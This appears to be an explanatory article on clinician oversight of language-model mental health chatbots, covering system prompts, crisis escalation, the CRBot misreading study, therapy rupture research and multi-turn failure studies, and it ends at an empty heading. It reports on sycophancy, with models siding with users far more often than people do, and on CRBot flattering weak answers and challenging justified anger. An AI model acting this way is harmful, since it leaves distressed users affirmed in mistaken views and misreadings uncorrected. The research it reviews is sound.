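# Clinician oversight and prompt revision as safeguards when language models deliver mental health support

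## How language models deliver mental health support, and where clinicians come in

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what is likely to follow the text it has so far. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on such models, and so do many newer apps marketed for stress, anxiety or low mood. A person types a worry, the model answers, and the exchange can last an hour and look much like a counselling session. Developers have two main safeguards for these conversations. Clinicians help write and revise the model's standing instructions, and clinicians also watch conversations, review them and step in.

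Many people already use chatbots for mental health support. In November 2025, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had turned to one for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). Of these users, 63% had told nobody, and 92% called the advice at least somewhat helpful, though the researchers caution that the high rating may owe more to sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user's account when it should examine it) than to good guidance. Among US adults, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) put the share who use chatbots for emotional support or advice at 10%. Estimates vary widely with the sample. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* cites a figure of 48.7% from an online survey of 499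 adults who identified themselves as having a mental health condition.

Research has not kept up with use. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of general-purpose models. Only seven were prospective, collecting data as people used the model, while 37 relied on written scenarios or simulations. The reviewers judged the evidence too uncertain to support routine unsupervised use. They excluded self-help outside clinical care, which is presumably how most of the young people in RAND's survey use these tools.

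### How a chat system produces a reply

A model builds its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Suppose a user writes that her sister has stopped calling. After the opening words "That sounds", the model might give "painful" a probability of 30%, "really" 25% and "lonely" 10%. The software usually picks at random in proportion to these probabilities, because always taking the most likely token tends to produce flat, repetitive prose. So the same message may get a reply about loneliness one time and a reply about a family quarrel another time. Developers can turn the randomness down, but hosted services often still give slightly different replies at the lowest setting. If a clinician tests a difficult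 message once and gets a good answer, a user who sends the same message may not get the same answer.

The user's latest message is often a small part of the text that the model works from. The model does not retain earlier messages between replies, so the software typically supplies them again at every turn. In an early version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) described a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with a role, in which the model plays the assistant.

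The first item on the list is the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model, usually hidden from the user. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes it, for the company's coding product, as text that always loads first and that the user never sees. A mental health product works the same way. Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, offers an AI coach for use between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes the coach's instructions, which direct the model to support reflection and the practice of skills, and forbid it to act as a therapist, diagnostician or prescriber. The software can also fetch extra guidance on subjects such as relationships or substance use. Three of the paper's five authors work for Grow Therapy.

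Developers often add example dialogues, short conversations whose tone and order of steps the model tends to follow. In *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked with clinicians on ten of these for a chatbot named CRBot. The conversation with the user follows the examples, and the user may well ask for something that the system prompt rules out. Model developers therefore need rules for such conflicts. OpenAI calls its framework, described in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the Chain of Command.

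All of this has to fit into the context window, which is the text, including earlier conversation, that the model can use when it writes a reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and warns that accuracy and recall fall as the amount of text grows. Some chat apps drop the oldest messages when space runs short. Others have the model summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, a procedure that Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* describes. An app may also store notes from one conversation and insert them at the start of the next. Something a person mentioned in passing on Monday may therefore appear in Thursday's conversation only as a line in the model's notes, or not at all.

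### What a therapist would be doing

Much of the work on therapy-like systems starts from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), partly because its steps are explicit enough to write as instructions. CBT is a structured talking treatment, widely studied for depression and anxiety, that addresses how thoughts, emotions and behaviour affect one another.

To choose a technique, a therapist first needs a formulation, which is a working explanation of what keeps a person's problem going. For a first-year student who dreads seminars and never speaks in them, the formulation might be that she keeps quiet because she expects the others to think her stupid. Keeping quiet brings relief, but it also stops her from finding out what they would have thought, so she is just as afraid the following week. A formulation is provisional, and the client's answers can overturn it. If it emerges that she works night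 shifts and is too tired to follow the discussion, the therapist would do better to talk about sleep and money.

If the first explanation is correct, the therapist may choose cognitive restructuring, in which a person identifies, tests and replaces a distorted thought. Wang and colleagues divide it into exploration, evaluation and substitution.

In exploration, the therapist helps the client identify the situation that triggers the distress and the thought that goes with it. The student remembers last Tuesday, when she had a question ready and thought, "If I ask this, everyone will know I don't belong here." In evaluation, she and the therapist examine whether the evidence supports that thought. They discuss whether anyone has ever reacted that way, and what she thought of the man who asked something obvious the week before. She recalls that she was grateful to him. In substitution, she replaces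 the thought with one that fits the evidence better, perhaps "Some people may find my question basic, and a few will be glad somebody asked." Telling herself she is brilliant would not help, because she would not believe it.

In CBT, collaborative empiricism means that therapist and client investigate a thought together, gathering evidence for and against it, rather than the therapist trying to win an argument. Wang and colleagues note that even small shifts in tone, timing or directness may affect the outcome. The order of the steps also matters, because if exploration settles on a thought that wasn't causing the trouble, even a careful evaluation of it may not help the client.

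### Supervision between human therapists

Therapists make this kind of mistake too, and clinical supervision is one of the profession's regular checks. A therapist meets regularly with another clinician, usually a more experienced one, to discuss what clients in current cases have said, how the therapist understands their problems, and what the therapist has done and plans to do next. The supervisor asks questions, suggests other explanations and watches for danger to the client. When the therapist is a trainee, the supervisor commonly also has some formal responsibility for the work.

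However, the supervisor is seldom in the room, and much depends on what the therapist remembers and chooses to report. Experts can evaluate recorded sessions, but in the University of Utah's *How far can automation and AI support psychotherapy?*, Zac Imel, a professor of educational psychology, calls this method slow, unreliable and rarely used.

A chat system can keep a complete written record of its conversations, which most supervisors of therapists never get. But while a therapist who accepts a supervisor's criticism can act on it with the next client, a clinician's comment on a transcript doesn't change the model's behavior until somebody edits the system prompt, alters the surrounding software or retrains the model.

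### Four levels of automation

"AI therapy" is a loose label that includes software that never communicates with clients. In *A Framework for Automation in Psychotherapy* (*Current Directions in Psychological Science*), Imel, Creed, Kious and colleagues (2026) sort these technologies into four categories.

| Category | What the software does | Who settles the words the client receives |
|---|---|---|
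| A. Scripted content | Selects among replies that people wrote in advance | The people who wrote the script |
| B. AI evaluates therapists | Reviews sessions and gives feedback or ratings | The therapist |
| C. AI assists therapists | Suggests interventions or phrasing during the work | The therapist |
| D. AI talks to clients | Generates its own replies, with or without supervision | The model |

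Vivek Srikumar, a computer scientist and co-author, compares the range to driver assistance in cars, with the AI therapist as the self-driving extreme. A scripted system may choose an unsuitable reply, but somebody could have read every possible reply before launch, which is impossible in category D because the model writes its replies during the conversation. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Therabot Is In* lists factors that should guide the choice of category: the clinical risk, the evidence, the complexity of the judgement and whether human backup is available. Srikumar asks why anyone would deploy the riskiest version when lighter ones could already help clinicians. That is a fair question for a clinic deciding what to buy, but it applies less to people who already have ChatGPT on their phones. Imel also co-founded Lyssn, which sells AI for quality improvement in behavioural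 health, and so has a commercial interest in category B.

Systems that talk to the person seeking help fall under A or D, and those that generate their replies with a language model fall under D, which therefore includes very different products. ChatGPT, as most people use it, is a general chatbot with no clinician involved. Wellness apps are narrower. *AI Enters the Mental-Health Chat With Little Scientific Evidence Behind It*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times, describes Ebb, from the meditation company Headspace, as a companion that listens, coaches and directs users to health content, with a 30-minute limit to discourage dependence. Talkspace, an online therapy platform, says that therapists oversee its chatbot Tee and can send a person in crisis to an emergency room. Lyra Health restricts its bot to patients who are also in therapy on its platform. Grow Therapy's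 coach has a similar link to care, and the treating therapist can read the client's conversations with it.

So it is hard to judge how much protection a user has from the letter D or the product's name. Talkspace markets Tee as a "guide" and says that it does not provide treatment, but Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association argues that some of these tools may in effect be providing therapy. Whether a tool provides therapy can also change a clinician's legal duties.

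### In the loop and on the loop

These products differ mainly in how people oversee them, and two standard terms describe this oversight. Human-in-the-loop means that a person checks each output, before or after it reaches the user. Checking beforehand can stop a bad reply but makes the user wait, while checking afterwards can only lead to a correction. Human-on-the-loop means that people oversee the system as a whole and review selected conversations.

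The term "human in the loop" is used in different ways. *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare*, an earlier proposal, applies it to a middle stage of automation, in which software helps with the main task under human oversight. The narrower meaning, that somebody read each message, is more useful to anyone assessing a product because it is a definite claim.

Scult and colleagues favour the on-the-loop arrangement, and the size of their service may help explain why. Grow Therapy's coach held 352,649 conversations in about ten months, or more than 1,100 a day. Clinicians would need nearly a hundred hours a day to read them all at five minutes each.

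### Where a clinician can act

Clinicians can do more than read messages, beginning with the system's design. At Grow Therapy, licensed clinical psychologists wrote the prompts and barred the coach from adjusting a treatment plan, recommending medication, offering a diagnostic impression or guiding someone through trauma.

Testing comes next, before real clients depend on the system. Therapists can try it themselves and write scenarios for a simulated client, a language model or actor playing a person in distress. In one of Grow Therapy's scenarios, the client first asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals that he is taking more of his prescribed medication than he should. An LLM judge, a second language model, scores the resulting conversations against a rubric that clinicians wrote, and the company compares a sample of the judge's scores with human ratings. This is much the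 same technique as category B, except that a machine replaces the therapist.

Clinicians are usually not present during a live conversation. At Grow Therapy, a model separate from the AI coach assesses each message for danger using a protocol that clinicians designed. In serious cases, the software pauses the conversation, shows crisis resources and notifies the treating therapist, who decides whether the client can use the coach again. This is a form of escalation, which means passing a conversation from the model to a clinician or crisis service.

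Later review is the closest thing to traditional supervision. The company's psychologists and social workers read a selection of conversations. They start with safety events, give extra attention to conversations that scored badly or ran unusually long, and include a random sample of unflagged ones for comparison. Engineers and clinicians then use the findings to change the prompts, the thresholds for intervention and the automated scoring.

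## How one misreading changes the course of a session

A misreading happens when the model takes a person's words to mean something the person did not mean. Misreadings matter more in cognitive restructuring than between friends, because a misreading during exploration carries over into the two steps that follow.

CRBot, a chatbot for cognitive restructuring that Wang and colleagues built with clinicians, provides detailed examples. Researchers had mostly evaluated such systems with automatic scores or by asking experts who hadn't seen conversations from real users. Wang and colleagues instead let people use CRBot on their own, then gave the transcripts to mental health professionals.

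### The CRBot study

Five professionals with 5 to 35 years of counselling experience helped design the chatbot. They tried it over video calls while thinking aloud, and worked with the researchers on the system prompt and the ten example dialogues. The prompt gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the role of a cognitive behaviour therapist, which Grow Therapy's instructions forbid its coach to take. The examples covered five situations. In one, the user completes every step without trouble. In the others, the user has no distorted thought, does not accept that a thought is distorted, cannot find evidence against it, or cannot think of an alternative.

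The researchers invited 150 people from the participant pool of their earlier projects and excluded anyone whose questionnaire answers indicated severe distress. Nineteen people aged 18 to 23 took part. They averaged 5.6 on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, and 5.2 on the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. A score of 5 is the usual threshold for mild symptoms on both.

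The team took four safety measures. Each session opened with a notice that CRBot was no replacement for professional counselling. A separate GPT-4 prompt scanned the user's messages for signs of self-harm or extreme distress, and CRBot showed helplines and other crisis resources if the scan detected suicidal thoughts. The team read the logs on a dashboard several times a day to find people who might need a therapist. Professionals on the team also checked CRBot's output regularly and could step in. Most of these measures were meant to catch danger, and only the professionals' checks had much chance of catching a user spending a session on the wrong thought.

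The 19 users produced 95 conversations. In an average conversation, CRBot wrote 248 words and the user wrote 94 over seven or eight messages. Users averaged about a dozen words per message, so the model often had little information to work with.

Four other professionals reviewed the transcripts. Each received 24 conversations, about 18 pages, and talked the researchers through them in roughly three hour-long calls. Some conversations went to more than one reviewer, and when reviewers disagreed, they reread the text and tried to agree. The four sets total 96 conversations including these duplicates, so a few of the 95 distinct conversations may have gone unread.

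All four reviewers agreed that CRBot followed the steps of exploration, evaluation and substitution, and one was pleased that it did so without announcing each step. Another found its questions similar to a therapist's. The reviewers also praised how it asked for evidence on both sides of a thought and acknowledged people's feelings without using the same phrase every time. The misreadings therefore occurred in a system that, by the reviewers' account, was doing recognisable cognitive restructuring, and somebody who checked only whether CRBot followed the protocol could easily have missed them.

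### What CRBot misread

One user described feeling embarrassed, and CRBot summed up the experience as "tough". A reviewer objected that this put the listener's opinion of embarrassment at the centre of the conversation. A therapist would normally repeat the client's word and ask what was embarrassing and who was there. Embarrassment usually involves an audience, so the thought worth testing is probably about what those people now think of the client. "Tough" leads more naturally to talk of getting through a hard time, and the other people may never come up.

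Another user was stressed about not having completed enough work. CRBot assumed the only cause was dissatisfaction with their progress. A reviewer wanted to know whether the user had done no work, or had worked but did not believe it was enough. A therapist would have asked, because the answer affects which thought the session should address.

When a user was angry with someone, CRBot challenged the anger as though it came from a distorted thought. A reviewer pointed out that the anger might be a healthy reaction. A therapist would first find out what had happened. If the other person had behaved badly, the therapist and client might discuss what boundary to set, or what the client needed and was not getting. Wang and colleagues suspect that the design was partly responsible because it prioritized finding and correcting negative feelings. The example dialogues may also have contributed. One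 showed a user with no distorted thought to correct, and another showed a user who wrongly denied that a thought was distorted. The model could confuse a person who is angry for good reason, and says so, with either of these users.

CRBot also treated "maybe" as agreement and went on to the replacement thought. In one reviewer's experience, "maybe" is often closer to no. Another said that clients answer "sure, maybe" when they hear the healthier thought before they are ready for it, and that this is the time to pause and explore the doubt. A therapist in the room would usually also hear the hesitation, but CRBot had only the typed word. If it moves on too soon, the user may end up with a replacement thought they don't believe.

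In the last case, the problem was a pattern across several messages. A user kept giving short, uninterested replies while CRBot carried on with the steps. A reviewer explained that therapists consider replies together, and that these suggested the user did not want to engage. A therapist might have mentioned the reluctance openly, asked whether something else was going on, or tried a different technique. Reluctance is hard to recognize in text, though, because the users in this study wrote short messages anyway. Wang and colleagues give a sudden drop from a person's usual message length as a possible sign of withdrawal, and this would probably be more informative than shortness itself.

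Some of CRBot's other habits could make a misreading harder to notice. It praised users freely, and seemed to do so most when they were contributing least. When one user barely offered an example against a distorted thought, CRBot called it a great example. It also sometimes ended questions with "right?", and a reviewer warned that anxious people often agree with such questions whether or not they believe the answer. A user who agrees out of politeness gives the model no sign that anything has gone wrong. Other users do object, as when CRBot suggested that a user who had forgotten a friend's birthday explain the lapse, and the user replied that this would be rude.

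Wang and colleagues give themes and examples but no counts, so we don't know how often any of this happened. The reviewers judged from transcripts, and the person who typed "maybe" may have meant yes. The users were few, young and mostly well, and people in serious distress could write quite differently. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. More importantly, nobody measured harm or whether the users felt better or worse afterwards. The study shows that a chatbot designed with clinicians can misread people, and it gives good reasons to expect that a misreading can send a session off course. The reviewers found no ethical problem in these conversations. They worried more about the future, especially a chatbot giving advice to someone without information about their circumstances, such as a person with an abusive partner.

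### One message, two sessions

The reviewer's question about the unfinished work shows how much can depend on a single answer. Wang and colleagues do not follow either possibility to the end of a session, so this section uses two illustrative dialogues with imaginary students, Ines and Tom. Both students begin by saying, "I'm so stressed, I haven't got enough done on my essay." The therapist asks each how much they have written.

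Ines has written none of her essay. Every morning she opens the document, feels sick and goes to clean the kitchen. The therapist asks what goes through her mind when she sees the blank page, and after a while she says, "If I start, I'll find out I can't do it." Her answer suggests a formulation in which putting the essay off brings relief, so she does the same the next day and never discovers whether she could have written it. The thought to test is her prediction that starting will show she can't do it.

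The therapist asks the client what happened the last time she began an essay late. She remembers that the first page was dreadful, the second was better, and she passed. She settles on the thought "The first page will probably be bad, and I can fix it afterwards." Her homework is to write for ten minutes each morning before she does anything else. She notes beforehand how badly she expects it to go, and afterwards how it went.

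Tom has written 4,000 words of an essay that should be 3,000, and has redone the introduction six times. The therapist asks how he would know that he had done enough, and he has no idea. Asked what would happen if he handed it in tonight, he says, "My tutor would see that I don't really understand it." With Tom, the extra work keeps the problem going, because polishing the essay eases his worry for an hour or two but he never learns how his tutor would have received an ordinary draft. The thought to test is his prediction of how she would judge him.

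So the therapist asks what she wrote on his last two essays, and whether the final rewrites made any difference. He recalls that her comments were nearly all about the argument, which he had settled in the first draft. He ends with the thought "She'll find things to criticise, and that doesn't mean I haven't understood it." For homework he will stop at six o'clock, send her the draft as it stands, and compare her comments with what he predicted.

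Suppose a chatbot skips the first question and assumes, as CRBot did, that the stress comes from dissatisfaction with progress. Tom gets roughly the session he needs, but Ines gets the same session. The model asks what evidence she has that her work is not good enough. She has done no work, so she answers vaguely, perhaps "I guess it might be okay." The model treats this as agreement and helps her towards a thought such as "What I've done is good enough." It then suggests that she stop at six and rest. The transcript contains exploration, evaluation and substitution in the right order, but Ines now has a reason to leave the essay for another day.

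The opposite mistake would be bad for Tom. If the model assumed he was avoiding the essay and suggested he start with ten minutes a day, he might well take the suggestion as confirmation that he had hardly done anything.

Either student could correct the model. Ines might type, "No, I mean I haven't written anything," and that could be enough. But she came with a vague feeling of stress, so she may accept an explanation that sounds professional, at least for a few minutes. Wang and colleagues recommend that a chatbot confirm with the user which concern to work on before it challenges any belief, and clinicians can write this check into the prompt.

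### Accuracy in human therapy

Researchers have studied accurate understanding mainly in psychodynamic therapy, which looks for recurring, often unconscious patterns in how a person feels and deals with others. Therapists in this tradition offer interpretations, which are statements that go beyond what the client has said and give it a new meaning or cause. CRBot did something similar when it attributed a user's stress to dissatisfaction with progress.

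*A Systematic Review of the Association Between Interpretations and Immediate, Intermediate, and Distal Outcomes* (Zilcha-Mano, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) covers 18 samples with 1,011 patients. In one of the studies, Crits-Christoph and colleagues (1988) followed 43 patients of 28 therapists. Judges used transcripts to identify each patient's central pattern in relationships: what the patient wanted from other people, how others responded, and how the patient reacted to them. They then rated how closely the therapist's interpretations in two early sessions matched that pattern.

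Patients tended to improve more when therapists were accurate about the patient's wish and other people's responses. This accuracy had a correlation of 0.44 with one measure of improvement and 0.38 with another, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Accuracy about the patient's own reaction had no significant correlation with either measure (0.07 and 0.16).

In 1986, Silberschatz and colleagues studied a shorter time span in three patients. They rated how well each interpretation fitted the patient and how emotionally involved the patient became afterwards. Involvement rose more after better-fitting interpretations in all three cases. The correlation was 0.54 for the patient whose therapy went best, and 0.28 and 0.25 for the other two.

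This is thin evidence, because researchers measured accuracy in only these two of the 18 samples. Most of the others measured how much therapists interpreted, and the results were mixed. One comparison of ten successful and ten unsuccessful treatments found that therapists interpreted more in the unsuccessful ones. *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome*, another systematic review, also found both positive and negative correlations between what therapists said and how patients' symptoms changed. A correlation with accuracy also does not show that accuracy caused the improvement, because patients who are doing well may be easier to understand.

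Drawing on clinical experience and a few studies, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues suggest that therapists offer an interpretation as a tentative hypothesis and then explore how the patient reacts to it. This advice would have suited most of the CRBot cases. A question may do just as well. In 18 sessions that Hill and colleagues studied, patients gained no more insight from interpretations than from open questions about what their feelings or behaviour might mean. They also tended to collaborate more after the questions, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

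### When client and therapist pull apart

Accuracy may also affect how well client and therapist work together. *Strengths and Limits of Psychodynamic Intervention Rating Scale (PIRS)* describes a study by Junod and colleagues in which therapists commented on patients' defences, the habits of mind that keep painful feelings at a distance. The alliance, meaning the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy, was stronger in sessions where the comments matched the defence the patient was using. Alliance is among the more dependable predictors of how therapy turns out. *The role of interpersonal coordination dynamics in alliance rupture and repair processes* cites a meta-analysis of 295 studies and more than 30,000 patients that found a correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome.

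*Predicting the Effect of Cognitive Therapy for Depression* (Castonguay, Goldfried and colleagues, 1996) describes a close human parallel to CRBot's behaviour. The study examined one session from each of 30 depressed clients in cognitive therapy, half of whom also took medication. Clients with a stronger therapeutic alliance improved more. But the more a therapist focused on links such as the effect of distorted thoughts on mood, the more depressed the client tended to be at the end of treatment, on at least one of the two depression scales (a correlation of 0.44). This correlation was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the quality of the alliance.

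To find out why, they looked closely at the 15 sessions that used this technique most. In six, the alliance was good and the clients joined in examining their thoughts. In the other nine, the alliance was below average. In eight of these, the client either disputed that distorted thoughts were the problem or was reluctant to work on them, and the therapist generally responded by pressing the point harder.

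One woman had seen her husband driving with another woman and wanted to talk about how much it hurt. The therapist kept trying to fit her experience into the cognitive model, in which situations lead to thoughts and thoughts lead to feelings, and focused on her thoughts about her husband's unfaithfulness as the cause of her sadness and rage. She insisted that she had every reason to think and feel as she did, and refused to do the exercise. Whenever she returned to what had happened, the therapist redirected her to her thoughts. In two other sessions, the strain between client and therapist did come up, but the therapists treated it as another product of distorted thinking.

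This closely resembles how CRBot handled anger and short replies. The therapists were experienced clinicians but new to cognitive therapy, and they were following a treatment manual that told them to challenge a client's doubts about the treatment. Castonguay and colleagues think the manual may have made them more rigid than they would have been in ordinary practice. A system prompt is also a kind of manual, and a model that follows it closely may have the same problem. However, with only 30 clients and correlational data, the researchers could not establish that pressing clients caused the harm. *Integrative Cognitive Therapy for Depression* (Castonguay, Schut and colleagues, 2004) describes a version of cognitive therapy the group later tried, with added procedures for such moments.

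Psychotherapy researchers call these moments ruptures, meaning breakdowns in collaboration or strains in the bond. The client or therapist moves away from the other person or the work in a withdrawal rupture, and against the other person or the work in a confrontation rupture. The user who gave CRBot repeated short replies may have been withdrawing, while the betrayed wife was openly confronting her therapist.

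Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026), in *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes*, combined four studies with 301 clients and found that ruptures correlated with poorer outcomes (r = −0.21). They could not tell which came first. Ruptures may hold people back, but people who aren't improving may also be more likely to fall out with their therapists. Two of the four samples consisted of people with personality disorders, and a third sample consisted of men in treatment for sexual offences. These clients are very different from a student worried about an essay. They also all had human therapists, so the correlation may not hold for chatbots.

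Clients seem to do better when therapists repair a rupture. This involves more than repairing a misreading, which means noticing it and correcting it within the conversation, because the therapist also has to win back the client's willingness to work together. *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders* summarises two meta-analyses. In 2011, Safran and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between repair and good outcomes in three studies with 148 clients. In 2018, Eubanks and colleagues found a correlation of 0.29 in eleven studies with 1,314 clients. However, *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* mentions a meta-analysis in which training therapists to repair ruptures had no significant effect on patients' outcomes.

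According to the same article, repair usually means that the therapist invites the client to talk about what has gone wrong, takes the client's experience of it seriously, and accepts at least part of the responsibility. This often requires leaving the treatment plan for a while. A therapist might have said to the user who gave CRBot those short replies, "I've been taking you through these steps, and I wonder if I've picked the wrong thing to work on." CRBot instead went on to the next step. A model persists like this partly because its earlier replies become part of the text from which it writes the next one.

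## Why a model builds on an early mistake, and how it can be corrected

A misreading often starts with something the person left out. Ines, the imaginary student who cannot start her essay, says she hasn't got enough done, but not whether she has written any of it. A model can ask her, or it can guess and carry on. If it guesses, it will tend to pick the most common meaning.

Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, argue that because a language model learns from the writing of a very large population, it responds to each message as though a typical member of that population had sent it. Their main example is a hypothetical patient with under-treated paranoid schizophrenia who writes, "The cartel is after me. What should I do?" Most people who wrote this would actually have a cartel after them, so advice to call the police or go into hiding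 would make sense. The same advice may strengthen this patient's delusion, and the patient may find it entirely suitable and so have no reason to object.

Developers can train a model further on examples from psychiatric patients, but Garcia and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. They cite 227 possible combinations of symptoms in major depression alone, and a person's circumstances matter as well as the diagnosis. In another of their examples, an anxious patient is running out of medication during a snowstorm, and the partner who usually calms them is stranded at work. A model given the diagnosis might still suggest calling the partner. Garcia and colleagues conclude that developers can reduce the problem but not remove it.

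This is a philosophical argument with invented patients, so it cannot show how often models make such mistakes. A system prompt about mental health also changes which replies are likely, and a current model might well treat the cartel message with more care. But the basic point also applies to Ines, who has no delusions, because her message has a gap and the most common way to fill it is wrong for her.

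### How the guess becomes part of the conversation

Suppose the model replies, "It's hard when your work never feels good enough." Ines hasn't mentioned quality, but the model's next reply will be based on text that includes this sentence, so further talk of high standards becomes more likely. If Ines answers "I guess so", her apparent agreement is added to that text too. A few messages later, the conversation contains far more about perfectionism, most of it written by the model, than about the unwritten essay.

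Researchers have measured this tendency on other tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted errors into the record of a model's earlier turns. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models were just as susceptible, at least among those that don't reason at length before answering. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a test of seven models on multiple-choice questions, with wrong answers already in the conversation. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of those earlier mistakes. Seeing earlier answers also made the models more confident, even when the answers were incorrect.

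People reduce this risk by checking that they understand each other as they talk, which linguists call grounding. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, compared conversations between people with conversations between people and models. The models were three times less likely than people to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. Early grounding failures also predicted later breakdowns. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) describes a building task in which people often asked "like that?" after a step, which the models in the study never did.

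### What happens when information arrives in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested how well models perform when a user explains what they want a little at a time. The paper won a Best Paper Award at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026).

The researchers split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. The tasks included writing computer code, querying databases, summarising documents and solving school maths problems. In one maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, loses two every 15 minutes to melting, and wants 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asked only how long it would be before Jay was ready, then supplied the other facts, at most one per turn. Fifteen models attempted the instructions ten times in each of three formats: the original, a single message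 listing all the pieces, and a conversation that revealed them gradually. This produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

Models scored 39% lower on average when they received the instructions in pieces over a conversation than when they received the original instructions. When they received all the pieces in one message, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instructions was not the main cause of the drop.

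Laban and Hayashi separated the loss into two parts. Aptitude is how well a model does in its best runs on an instruction, measured at the 90th percentile. Unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs, measured from the 90th percentile to the 10th. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. On the same instruction, a model's best and worst runs were about 50 points apart on a 100-point scale. The models could often still solve the problem, but their success varied greatly between runs. With randomness at its lowest setting, the gap was still around 30 points.

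Answering too early seems to be part of the explanation. On the code and maths tasks, models averaged 30.9 points when they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. These conversations may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that waiting helps. Early assumptions also seemed to persist in later answers. Even the correct programs that models wrote in gradual conversations were 27% longer than those they wrote from a complete instruction.

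None of the tasks was therapy, so applying these results to a counselling session is an inference. The results may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers did not tell the models to explore before answering, as a therapy prompt normally would. They may also understate it, because the simulated user had every missing fact ready to reveal, whereas Ines may never mention that she hasn't started unless somebody asks.

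A translation test helps show which conversations are most at risk. Scores hardly changed when the text arrived in batches, because a new batch did not alter the sentences already translated. A formulation is more like the snowball problem, because new information can change the earlier work. If the therapist learns that Ines hasn't written a word, the whole plan for the session changes.

### How far restating everything helps

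Laban and Hayashi also tried repeating the user's information with two models on four of the tasks. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| How the model received the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Gradually | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Gradually, with earlier pieces repeated at every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
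| Gradually, with everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Restating everything at the end recovered about half the loss. But GPT-4o did another 14 points better, and GPT-4o-mini another 18, when given the same information in a new conversation. The main difference is that a new conversation contains none of the model's earlier attempts. Restating at the end is also hard in practice, since nobody knows in advance which turn will be the last.

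These models date from 2024, and newer ones do better in some respects. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and seven other models in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*. Their simulated users revealed details gradually, changed details they had already given, and switched to a related task. After two changes of each kind, GPT 5.5's accuracy on school maths fell from 99% to 80.5%, and Gemini's from 98% to 82%. Losses were smaller on some other tasks, such as software problems, where GPT 5.5 fell from 86% to 80% and Gemini from 86% to 84%.

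GPT 5.5 still solved 97% of the maths problems when the user only revised details, but 87.5% when the user only switched tasks. So if Ines corrects a single fact, a recent model will probably use the correction. It may have more trouble with a correction that changes what the session should be about. The simulated users also announced their changes clearly, which people in distress often don't do.

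Restating also helped on database queries with task switches, where GPT 5.5's score rose from 65% to 75% when the researchers added an accurate statement of the user's current aims at every turn. It scored 80% when it received the whole request at once. In a real session, the model would have to write the statement of aims itself, and might include the misreading.

### Why sycophancy makes repair less likely

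People are less likely to question a reply that supports them, even if it rests on a misreading. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often models give this kind of support and how it affects people.

They first gave 11 models 11,587 requests for advice, accounts of disputes and statements about harmful actions. The models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models on average took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

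Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. The researchers had made the chatbot sycophantic for only some of them.

Participants who received sycophantic replies felt more strongly that they were in the right, by about 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the live chat. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. Yet they rated the replies more highly, trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. The effects on judgement were much the same whether participants believed the reply came from an AI or a person, and whether its tone was warm or neutral. These results are ratings and intentions, and participants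 may have behaved differently later.

In an exploratory analysis reported in a preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or consider that person's point of view. This suggests how sycophancy could make a model's early mistake harder to correct. If a user describes a quarrel with her sister and leaves out how it began, a question about the sister might bring out the missing part. A model that takes the user's side is less likely to ask that question.

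Cheng and colleagues did not study misreadings, and sycophancy may not always prevent a model from correcting them. If Ines types "No, I haven't written anything," a model that tends to agree will probably accept the correction. Correction is harder when she hasn't noticed the mistake, because the model then has to be the first to question an explanation that both of them seem to have accepted.

### Ways to repair a misreading

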